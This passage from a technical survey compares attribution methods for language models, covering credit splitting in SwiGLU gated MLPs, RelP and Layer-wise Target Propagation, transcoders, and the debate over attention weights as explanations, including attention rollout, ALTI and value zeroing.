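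Matryoshka Attribution's lead of 0.74 over AttnLRP was the same on separate test data, but the measure is biased in its favor. Its training maximizes the difference between the two answers' scores, which the test also measures, and a partial model can score higher than the full one. A value of 2.06 means that the circuits had, on average, about twice the full model's preference for the right answer, whereas a faithful copy would score about 1. On compactness, which counts only whether the right answer wins, Matryoshka Attribution and Integrated Gradients were nearly equal, at 0.48 and 0.47.

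The ranking changed again when Arora and colleagues scored individual MLP neurons at each token in Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over eight grammar and arithmetic tasks, Gradient×Input kept 1.49 of the score difference, Integrated Gradients 1.47, AttnLRP 1.63 and Matryoshka Attribution 6.22. Integrated Gradients had the best compactness at 0.60, followed by Matryoshka Attribution at 0.56, AttnLRP at 0.54 and Gradient×Input at 0.48. The poor result of plain gradients for whole heads and MLP layers therefore did not recur for single neurons, at least when the measure is the score difference.

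## Gated MLPs in current language models

Every layer of a Llama or Qwen model contains a SwiGLU product, $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x)\odot(W_u x)$, and an attribution method has to divide credit between its gate branch and its up branch. The signal-take-all rule worked well for most LSTMs, but it has weaker support here because both branches start from projections of the same vector, the gate can grow without limit, and either branch can carry content.

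### Why the gate is harder to ignore

The Taylor argument for signal-take-all in LSTMs depends on the gate never being zero. The gate in a SwiGLU unit uses SiLU, which is zero when its input is zero. Either branch can therefore make the unit's output zero, so the argument no longer rules out giving the gate credit.

For large positive inputs, a SiLU gate roughly equals its input. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) found that suppressing this range made trained language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters perform worse.

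When the gate's input $g$ is large, the unit computes approximately $gu$, where $u$ is the output of the up branch. Swapping the branches would then change almost nothing, as another way of writing the product makes clear:

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\big]$$

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes a strongly active unit by a single input direction, which is the sum of the unit's two weight vectors if $u$ is positive and their difference if $u$ is negative.

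The weights of trained models suggest that the usual roles are common but not universal. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what each unit reads with what it writes in 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the units write along a direction that they also read. More than 80% of these write along the up branch's direction, and the gate acts as a condition. But some units write along the gate's direction, and the up branch sets only the amount and the sign. In OLMo-7B, for example, one unit's gate detects whether the model is already predicting "when", and its up branch responds to words about time. The unit then raises or lowers the score for "when".

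*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested the gate and up branches separately in six small language models. For pairs of contrasting inputs, the experiment replaced one branch's activation with its average over the pair, which removes the difference between the inputs from that branch alone. Replacing the up branch's activation had the larger effect in every model, changing the paper's measure by 0.064 to 0.123, compared with 0.008 to 0.056 for the gate.

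### One unit worked through

Suppose the gate of a SwiGLU unit reads feature $A = 2$ and the up branch reads feature $B = 3$. Since $\mathrm{SiLU}(2) = 2 \times 0.881 = 1.76$, the output is $1.76 \times 3 = 5.28$.

| Method | $A$ (gate) | $B$ (up) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| Gradient×Input, sigmoid inside SiLU constant | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |
| Gate held constant (signal-take-all) | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
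| Equal split, ordinary gradient through SiLU | 3.27 | 2.64 | 5.91 |
| Equal split, sigmoid inside SiLU constant | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 2.94 | 2.34 | 5.28 |

Gradient×Input makes the same two errors here as in Mamba. It counts the product twice and overstates the SiLU by 24%. Halving the gradient at the product corrects the first error, and holding the sigmoid constant corrects the second. Integrated Gradients gives $A$ slightly more than half of the output because SiLU curves upward between 0 and 2, which makes the output depend more steeply on $A$ than on $B$.

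Removing either feature would reduce the output to zero, so the score of 0 for $A$ is a serious omission. The Taylor argument does not support that score here either, because the nearest point with zero output is $(0, 3)$, which removes the gate's input and keeps $B$. An expansion around that point would give all the credit to $A$, the opposite of the result for LSTMs.

If both branches read the same feature, every rule that conserves relevance assigns that feature the whole output. The choice of rule matters when the branches read different features, and Gerstner and Schütze found that the two weight vectors are nearly orthogonal in most units. They also found that orthogonal vectors can detect the same concept. For instance, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with $(1, 1)$. If $(1, 1)$ represents a concept, branches with these weights each check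 for it separately. The two checks make the unit more selective and the choice of rule less important for that concept.

### Doubling over many layers

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that, if the sigmoid inside SiLU is held constant, ordinary gradients double the credit for any path through a gated MLP. The doubling compounds with each layer, so in a model made only of gated MLPs, the scores after 32 layers (the depth of Llama 3.1 8B) would sum to about 4.3 billion times the output.

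Residual connections reduce this greatly, because they carry part of the signal around each MLP without doubling it. Suppose the MLP supplies a fraction $r$ of the relevance in every layer and the residual connection supplies the rest. With normalization held constant and attention left out, each layer multiplies the total by

$$(1 - r) + 2r = 1 + r$$

After $L$ layers, the total is $(1+r)^L$ times the output, which is 21 times for $r = 0.1$ and 32 layers. The ranking of features can still be badly wrong, because a feature that acts through ten MLPs gets 1,024 times its proper weight relative to one that reaches the output directly.

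The sum of ordinary Gradient×Input scores may not reveal this problem, because the near-cancellation in normalization layers can hide it.

### Circuits of individual neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues applied the equal-split rule to individual neurons, the entries of the product $h$ before the down projection. Earlier researchers had usually scored the MLP's output, after that projection. They had often concluded that neurons were a poor basis for circuits and turned to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

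The scores come from a version of RelP whose backward pass treats the attention weights, the normalization factor and the sigmoid inside SiLU as constants, and halves the gradient at each product of the gate and up branches. The halving reduces the credit for a neuron's effects through later gated MLPs, which would otherwise count double at each one, but it does not divide the neuron's own activation.

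The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and four simple sentence templates in which the verb must agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each template, the researchers scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the result on 40 other pairs. They kept the highest-scoring neurons (the circuit), set all others to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb form remained. In a second test, they set only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should remove the preference.

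With Integrated Gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits built from MLP outputs. With RelP, the neurons matched sparse-autoencoder features. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, although the model has roughly 459,000 neurons at every token. RelP also needed one backward pass, compared with ten for Integrated Gradients.

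These small circuits do not account for the whole computation, because the attention heads kept running normally. The sentences are also simple and follow fixed patterns. RelP changes how attention, normalization and SiLU are treated as well as the product, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the equal split.

The method also produced interpretable results on a harder task. When the instruction-tuned model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons had high scores. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to change the top answer from the capital to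 the state on most of 50 such questions.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests larger units, here the connections between attention heads and whole MLPs. Its score measures how far circuits of different sizes deviate from the full model's behavior, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1, RelP and plain attribution patching both averaged 0.08 over five tasks, compared with 0.10 for EAP-IG and 0.74 for random selection, though Arora, Wu and colleagues describe RelP as the best method. RelP did better than attribution patching on the harder of two sets of science questions (0.15 versus 0.18) and worse on the easier set (0.15 versus 0.11). The RelP figures are for its best-performing variant.

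The benchmark therefore shows no clear advantage from correcting the double counting when the units are this large. However, RelP did better than ordinary gradients in the Matryoshka comparison, which scored components instead of connections and used a different measure.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same split in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* by working backward from a token the model might produce. A language model has an output vector $t$ for each token, and the token's score is the dot product of $t$ with the final residual stream. The method, LTP, converts $t$ into a new target vector at each earlier layer. A component's attribution is the dot product of its output with this vector.

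For one SwiGLU unit, let $w_G$, $w_U$ and $w_D$ be its gate, up and down weights. Write $s = w_G \cdot x$ for the gate's input, $v = w_U \cdot x$ for the up branch and $\lambda = w_D \cdot t$ for the unit's effect on the target. Leaving out the normalization factor, which LTP holds constant, the two branches give

$$t_{\text{up}} = \mathrm{SiLU}(s)\,\lambda\, w_U, \qquad t_{\text{gate}} = \frac{\mathrm{SiLU}(s)}{s}\, v\, \lambda\, w_G$$

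The first formula freezes the gate. The second freezes the up branch and replaces SiLU with a straight line from zero to its actual value. LTP then combines them:

$$t_{\text{unit}} = \mu\, t_{\text{up}} + (1-\mu)\, t_{\text{gate}}$$

Multiplying either branch's vector by $x$ gives $\mathrm{SiLU}(s)\,v\,\lambda$, the unit's full contribution, so the combination conserves relevance for any $\mu$. The default, $\mu = 0.5$, is the equal-split rule with the sigmoid held constant, because $\mathrm{SiLU}(s)/s = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s)$. In the worked example with $\lambda = 1$, it assigns 2.64 to each feature.

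In the main test, Jantsch and colleagues scored the input tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced the vectors of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros, and in a separate run kept only those tokens. The score in the next table is the area under the curve for keeping the tokens minus the area under the curve for removing them.

| Method | Facts | Question answering | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
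| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention weights, averaged | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Gradient×Input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |

LTP led the next-best method by 8.5, 2.4 and 18.3 points. But averaged attention weights did better than LTP on movie reviews with Llama-2-7B-Chat (31.85 to 26.32), and a method called DePass did better than LTP on facts with Qwen3-4B (20.50 to 15.83).

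A similar test ranked attention heads and MLP neurons. On facts, LTP scored 123.5, and a simple ranking of attention heads by activation size scored 92.8. On indirect-object prompts, the simple ranking scored higher, with 92.9 to LTP's 86.9. Scores can exceed 100 because a partial model can outperform the full one, as in the Matryoshka comparison.

These margins are little evidence of whether LTP improves on LRP, since Jantsch and colleagues included no LRP method in the comparison. For attention, LTP by default gives half the credit to values and a quarter each to queries and keys, and it uses the same linear approximation of the softmax as AttnLRP. Its default rules for products are therefore those of AttnLRP in another form. LTP also loses relevance at the softmax. On 200 factual prompts, the normalized error in the sum of its scores was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for Gradient×Input. Gradient×Input's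 error of about 1 is consistent with the near-cancellation in normalization layers.

In a further experiment, Jantsch and colleagues varied $\mu$, the share of credit given to the up branch, while keeping the attention rules at their defaults. At $\mu = 1$, the method freezes the gate.

| Up branch's share | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, movie reviews | 32.42 | 38.06 | 38.26 | 26.15 |
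| Components, indirect objects | 144.35 | 148.56 | 87.74 | 45.04 |

These numbers are comparable only within a row, since the default scored 38.26 on movie reviews here but 30.17 in the main test. Freezing the gate gave the worst result in both rows. For input tokens, an even split was close to the best. For components, scores were much higher when the gate got most of the credit, peaking at 153.37 when it got 90% (a share of 0.1). These high scores are weak evidence that the gate deserves that much, because they partly reflect a measure that rises when components that work against the right answer are left out.

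### What a frozen gate leaves out

Freezing the gate remains useful because it makes the MLP linear. Popovič and Färber (2026) did this in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* to follow the outputs of attention heads through the MLP. They wanted to find which activations best reveal the relation a model is recalling, such as "child" when it names an actor's son. They fixed the gates and normalization factors at their values from an ordinary forward pass, so that they could send each head's contribution through the MLP separately.

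A linear classifier trained on these results distinguished five types of relation with 89.99% accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier trained on the heads' contributions before the MLP reached 91.09%, so the extra step did not help. However, it raised accuracy from 64.59% to 71.59% when the classifiers used only the part of each head's contribution that came from the first entity in the sentence.

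This approximation leaves out each head's influence on the gate. In the worked example, suppose one head supplies feature $A$ and another supplies feature $B$. With the gate frozen at 1.76, the first head's contribution to the unit is 0 and the second's is 5.28, even though the unit would output nothing without the first head. Popovič and Färber did not compare other treatments of the gate, so it is unknown how much influence the approximation missed in their experiments.

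### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder avoids the product by replacing the MLP with a simpler layer. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, train one to predict the MLP's output $y$ from its input $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\, x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D\, f$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert y - \hat y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

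The entries of $f$ are the transcoder's features. The first term of the loss penalizes inaccurate predictions, and the second penalizes the features' total activation so that only a few are active for any token. The coefficient $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the second penalty. Researchers hope such features are easier to interpret than neurons.

For a given input, the active features depend linearly on earlier ones. If an earlier feature $i$ writes the vector $d_i$ to the residual stream and a later feature $j$ reads along the vector $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

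$$f_i \,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

The number in brackets is the same for every input if we leave out normalization. Attention adds connections, which are also linear once the attention weights are fixed. Credit for an active feature is then the sum of one term for each earlier feature, plus a bias.

This makes attribution simple inside the transcoder, but it does not settle how to divide credit for the original MLP's product. Suppose a transcoder feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2A + 2B - 4.72)$. At $A = 2$ and $B = 3$ it gives 5.28, matching the SwiGLU unit's output, with contributions of 4 from $A$, 6 from $B$ and −4.72 from the bias. If we remove $A$, the SwiGLU unit outputs 0 but the transcoder feature still gives 1.28, so a transcoder can match the MLP's output on one input and still attribute that output incorrectly.

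In practice, transcoders do not predict the MLP's output exactly either. Ameisen and colleagues built their attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in these transcoders reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Cross-layer transcoders trained with the software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reached an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

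Attribution graphs represent the missing part with an error node for each token and layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that with these nodes, the replacement reproduces the original model exactly on the chosen prompt. But Ge and colleagues point out that error nodes have no incoming connections and no interpretation. Credit that reaches an error node stops there, so a graph can match the model's output exactly and still leave part of the output's cause unexplained.

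Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether transcoders also respond to small input changes as the original MLP does, by comparing the matrix of derivatives of each transcoder's outputs with the MLP's. For a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity of the two matrices was only about 0.3. Attribution relies on these derivatives, so this mismatch is a more direct sign than output error that attributions through a transcoder may be inaccurate.

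Almost all of the similarity came from transcoder features whose weights closely matched a single neuron of the original MLP. The remaining features reached a similarity of only about 0.05 on their own, and most did not reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the features that matched neurons often accounted for more than half of all feature activations in late layers.

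They also built a replacement for the MLP from its original neurons, keeping only the most active ones for each token and adding a trained linear correction to the output. With this replacement, the model's predictions were closer to the full model's than with transcoders, although the replacement reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. Without the correction, the neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures.

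Transcoders still have an advantage for very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such phrases as separate features.

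## Attention weights as explanations

The methods so far compute their scores from gradients, backward passes or interventions. An attention head already produces an attention weight for every token it attends to. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so they look like shares of credit, and many papers display them as heatmaps over the text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the assumption behind these heatmaps, that the tokens with the highest weights are responsible for the output.

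### The missing factor

Token $i$ adds the vector $a_i v_i$ to a head's output. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.05 adds a vector of length 0.04. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.4. The second token has a quarter of the first token's weight but adds a vector ten times as long.

The effect on the model's output also depends on direction. If $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the head's output, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between $v_i$ and $g$, the value-only rule gives the token a score of

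$$a_i\, v_i^\top g = a_i\,\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta_i$$

A heatmap of attention weights shows only the first factor. The weights are also never negative, so a token that strongly opposes the output can look like its main support.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and compared each token's attention weight with the length of its weighted value vector after the head's output projection. In the head with the widest spread, the unweighted vectors ranged in length from 0.96 to 12.66. On average, the standard deviation of the unweighted lengths within a head was 22% of their mean.

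The largest discrepancies involved attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention and pass on little. BERT's main sink is the separator token that marks the end of each paragraph in these passages. Earlier work had found that this token gets very large weights, but that changing them did not affect BERT's predictions of hidden words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's value vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Since a head's weights must sum to 1, a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful. Putting it on a token with a short value vector keeps the head's output close to zero.

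BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter value vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with the attention weight (0.06). A heatmap of the weights therefore doesn't show this effect.

Including the values does not always remove the problem, since the value-only rule also credited LLaMA 2's start token in the Mount Everest example.

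### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace did not study transformers. In their main models, a bidirectional LSTM turns the words of a text into hidden states $h_t$, a single attention layer averages the states, and a final layer makes the prediction:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

They trained such models on seven text classification datasets, on question answering, and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking of words by attention weight with rankings by gradient size and by leave-one-out. Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they disagree on all of them. The last column below replaces the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately.

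| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentences, positive | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Movie reviews, positive | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes in hospital records, positive | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Posts about hockey | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Questions that need two supporting facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

A tau of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than either did with the LSTM's attention weights, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

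The numbers in the last column are high partly because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights constant when they computed gradients. If each state depends on a single word, the gradient for that word is its attention weight times another number, so the two rankings tend to agree. In an LSTM, each state also carries information about neighboring words. The attention weight then applies to the state at a given position, and the word at that position may have supplied only part of the state's content.

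Their second experiment asked whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small even when one word had most of the attention. They then searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ that differed as much as possible from the original while barely changing the prediction:

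$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets of weights share no words. For a two-class model, the total variation distance (TVD) is the change in predicted probability, and the limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification. The search often found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. For positive diagnoses of diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the record reveal the diagnosis.

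Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights. The model had learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text and froze everything else. They did not show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights.

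The search can also vary the weights in many ways. Movie reviews in this dataset average 179 tokens, and for a two-class model the new weights have to satisfy only two equations, one for summing to 1 and one for preserving the prediction. That leaves 177 free dimensions for a review of average length, as long as no weight becomes negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that one valid explanation does not exclude others.

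They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Uniform weights.** They trained the LSTM with equal attention on all positions. On two news datasets this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. They dropped these datasets, since attention cannot explain much in a model that does not need it.
- **Random seeds.** They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable on review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes, where large differences in the search are therefore less surprising.
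- **Guiding a simpler model.** They gave the LSTM's attention weights to a model that processes each word separately. If the weights identify informative words, they should help this model too.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second LSTM to match the first one's predictions with different attention, by minimizing $\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$. The subscripts $a$ and $b$ stand for the adversary and the original, KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training rewards that difference.

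The table gives F1 scores. The adversary in it is the one whose weights they also used as a guide, with $\lambda = 0.001$.

| Model | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, trained adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Separate words, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
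| Separate words, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Separate words, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Separate words, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simpler model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the LSTM's attention is not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that it is faithful, because the result shows that the highlighted words are informative about the task but not that the LSTM relied on them.

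A model can classify well even when its attention highlights the wrong words. On movie reviews, the adversary's attention weights lowered the simpler model's score to 0.700, well below its score with uniform weights, yet the adversary itself classified as well as the original LSTM. The adversary probably stayed accurate because an LSTM state at an unimportant word can contain information from the important words around it.

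With smaller values of $\lambda$, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries whose F1 scores were within 0.01 of the original on all four datasets but whose attention was very different, with an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51. This confirms Jain and Wallace's main point under a stricter test, although the effect was smaller than in the search over single texts. Neither experiment measures faithfulness directly. Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, and leave-one-out did badly on the LSTMs that Arras and colleagues trained to subtract.

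The two papers also use different standards. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a plausible account of a prediction can be useful even if it is not faithful, and the dispute does not undermine this use of attention. They too recommend caution to anyone who wants the one true explanation of a prediction.

In another 2019 experiment, Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance until the model's decision flipped. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), attention weights multiplied by their gradients predicted the important words better than the weights alone.

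### Following attention through the layers

Transformers make the difference between positions and words larger, because each layer mixes information between positions again. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Rollout averages the attention matrix $A^l$ of each layer over its heads, mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers:

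$$\hat A^l = \tfrac12 A^l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^L\, \hat A^{L-1} \cdots \hat A^1$$

Each entry of $R$ is a sum over all paths from an input token to a final position, where each path contributes the product of its weights. A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from the position to the token. It is much slower because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

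On a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, the last layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with leave-one-out scores. Rollout reached 0.71 and attention flow 0.70. On a larger pretrained model that classified sentiment, all three methods correlated only weakly with gradients, at 0.09 to 0.14.

Rollout adds the paths between layers and a rough version of the residual connection, but it leaves out the values, the normalization layers, the MLPs and the output. Its equal mixing of attention and the residual connection is also a guess. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi and colleagues found that well below half of a position's new vector comes from other positions. The error compounds over layers. If attention supplied 20% at each of 12 layers, 6.9% of a token's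 original content would reach the top through the residual connections alone, compared with 0.02% under rollout's assumption of 50%.

Abnar and Zuidema point out that rollout is also biased toward early tokens in language models that generate text. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so every position can attend to the first token. Suppose a text has three tokens and every position divides its attention evenly among the tokens available to it. After 12 layers, rollout gives the first token 94% of the credit at the last position, although no head gives it more weight than the other available tokens. *AtMan* (2023) proposed a method that manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output. In a question-answering test on a generative model, that method's average precision was 73.7, compared with 23.1 for rollout.

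Rollout is still in use. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to regression models but treats the result only as a description of how attention could spread information, not of how the hidden states change.

### Putting back the rest of the layer

Later methods include the parts that rollout leaves out. The norm-based analysis of Kobayashi and colleagues replaces the weight $a_i$ with the length $\lVert a_i v_i\rVert$, and their 2021 version also includes the residual connection and the normalization layer. Neither version accounts for direction. If three tokens add 2, 1 and −0.5 to a one-dimensional vector, the lengths are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the token that lowers the total still receives a positive score.

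Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, address this with ALTI. It uses the 2021 decomposition, in which the output $y_i$ of the attention block is a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each token, plus a bias. ALTI scores each vector by how close it is to the sum:

$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)$$

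The subscript 1 means that distances are sums of absolute differences, which prevents a few unusually large entries from dominating. In the example with one entry, the total is 2.5 and the three scores are 2, 1 and 0. ALTI no longer credits the opposing token, but it still cannot show that the token opposed the result. ALTI rescales the scores for each position to sum to 1 and multiplies them across layers as in rollout.

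In deletion tests, ALTI did better than Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients on every model and dataset that Ferrando and colleagues tried. Removing its highest-ranked words from movie reviews lowered BERT's confidence by 0.308 on average, compared with 0.214 for the best gradient method and 0.090 for rollout. But ALTI leaves out the MLPs and the final classifier. Its scores are the same for every class, so it cannot explain why a model chose one class over another.

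Value zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), includes the MLP by running the whole layer again. It sets token $j$'s value vector to zero in every head, leaves all queries, keys and attention weights unchanged, and measures how far the layer's output at position $i$ moves:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde x_i\big)$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the normal output and $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without token $j$'s value. This comparison changes only the token's content, so it does not measure the token's influence on the attention weights. The result is also a distance, so it has no sign.

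The paper compared these methods on sentences where BERT had to fill in a word that agrees with another, such as choosing "do" or "does" after "The pictures of Martha". In every layer, raw attention gave "pictures" and similar cue words less weight than random scores would have. The last column of the next table shows how well each method's scores, combined across layers, correlated with leave-one-out on a BERT model fine-tuned for this task.

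| Method | What it adds to the attention weights | What it leaves out | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | paths between layers, residual connection at one half | values, normalization, MLPs, output | −0.07 |
| Norms of weighted values | length of the values | direction, residual connection, normalization, MLPs, output | 0.14 |
| Norms, 2021 version | length of the values, residual connection, normalization | direction, MLPs, output | −0.17 |
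| ALTI | values with direction, residual connection, normalization | negative contributions, MLPs, output | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | values and the whole layer, including the MLP | signs, output | 0.31 |

Rollout's correlation of 0.71 on the small transformer did not carry over to BERT, although both tasks concern grammatical number. Adding the residual connection and normalization to the norms made the result worse, so including more of the layer did not always help. The paper's explanation is that the residual term dominates this measure, even though the vector it carries already contains context from earlier layers. Even value zeroing correlated only weakly, at 0.31, and the gradient-based DeepLIFT reached 0.21, slightly more than ALTI.

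ALTI-Logit, introduced in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), adds the missing output. For a candidate next word $w$, it first computes how much the content that attention moves from position $j$ in layer $l$ adds to the word's score. It then uses ALTI to trace position $j$ back to the input tokens:

$$R_s = \sum_l \sum_j \Delta^l_{w \leftarrow j}\; M^{\,l-1}_{js}$$

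The first factor is the change in the score, and the second is input token $s$'s share of position $j$ before layer $l$. The scores can now be negative, and they can explain the difference between two candidate words. GPT-2 XL was much more likely to choose an ungrammatical word when the relevant part of the sentence contributed little to this difference. Arras and colleagues later extended the method to Llama models. ALTI-Logit still treats the attention weights as fixed and does not trace credit through the MLPs.

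### Where a head reads and why the model answers

The studies behind the 2019 dispute mostly used encoder models for classification, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out. For current language models, it helps to separate two uses of attention weights.

Attention weights show where a head reads from, because they are the exact proportions in which it averages the value vectors at different positions. But they don't show what information the head reads from a position. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the position of "Sally" also holds a record of the preceding "Aunt". To explain why the head attends there, one has to examine its queries and keys.

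Attention weights are much less reliable for explaining the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a language model not to use a certain word, then measured its attention to that instruction at the moment it chose its answer. Among prompts where the word was a very likely answer, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it used the word anyway. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Average attention to the instruction therefore did not show whether the model would follow it, though averaging over heads and layers could hide differences in a few important heads.

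Averaging over heads is a separate problem because it gives a head that mostly attends to a sink as much influence as one that copies the answer. When Jantsch and colleagues tested averaged attention on Llama 3.1, it came close to their own method on question answering but fell far behind it on movie reviews.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that learns how to combine the attention weights of different heads to estimate each token's influence on the generated text. AT2 learns this by removing tokens from example prompts and measuring the effects on the generated text. On new text, it performed about as well as methods that require many removals, with much less computation. Using AT2 to remove unimportant parts of the context in question answering also improved the answers. Attention weights can thus predict which tokens influence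 an output, but AT2 first has to learn from interventions how much weight to give each head.

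## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

Attention scores determine, through a softmax, how much an attention head attends to each token. Each score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query-side input and in the key-side input separately. If we write each input as a sum of parts, the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part. These terms can help explain why a head attended to a token.

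### Expanding the score

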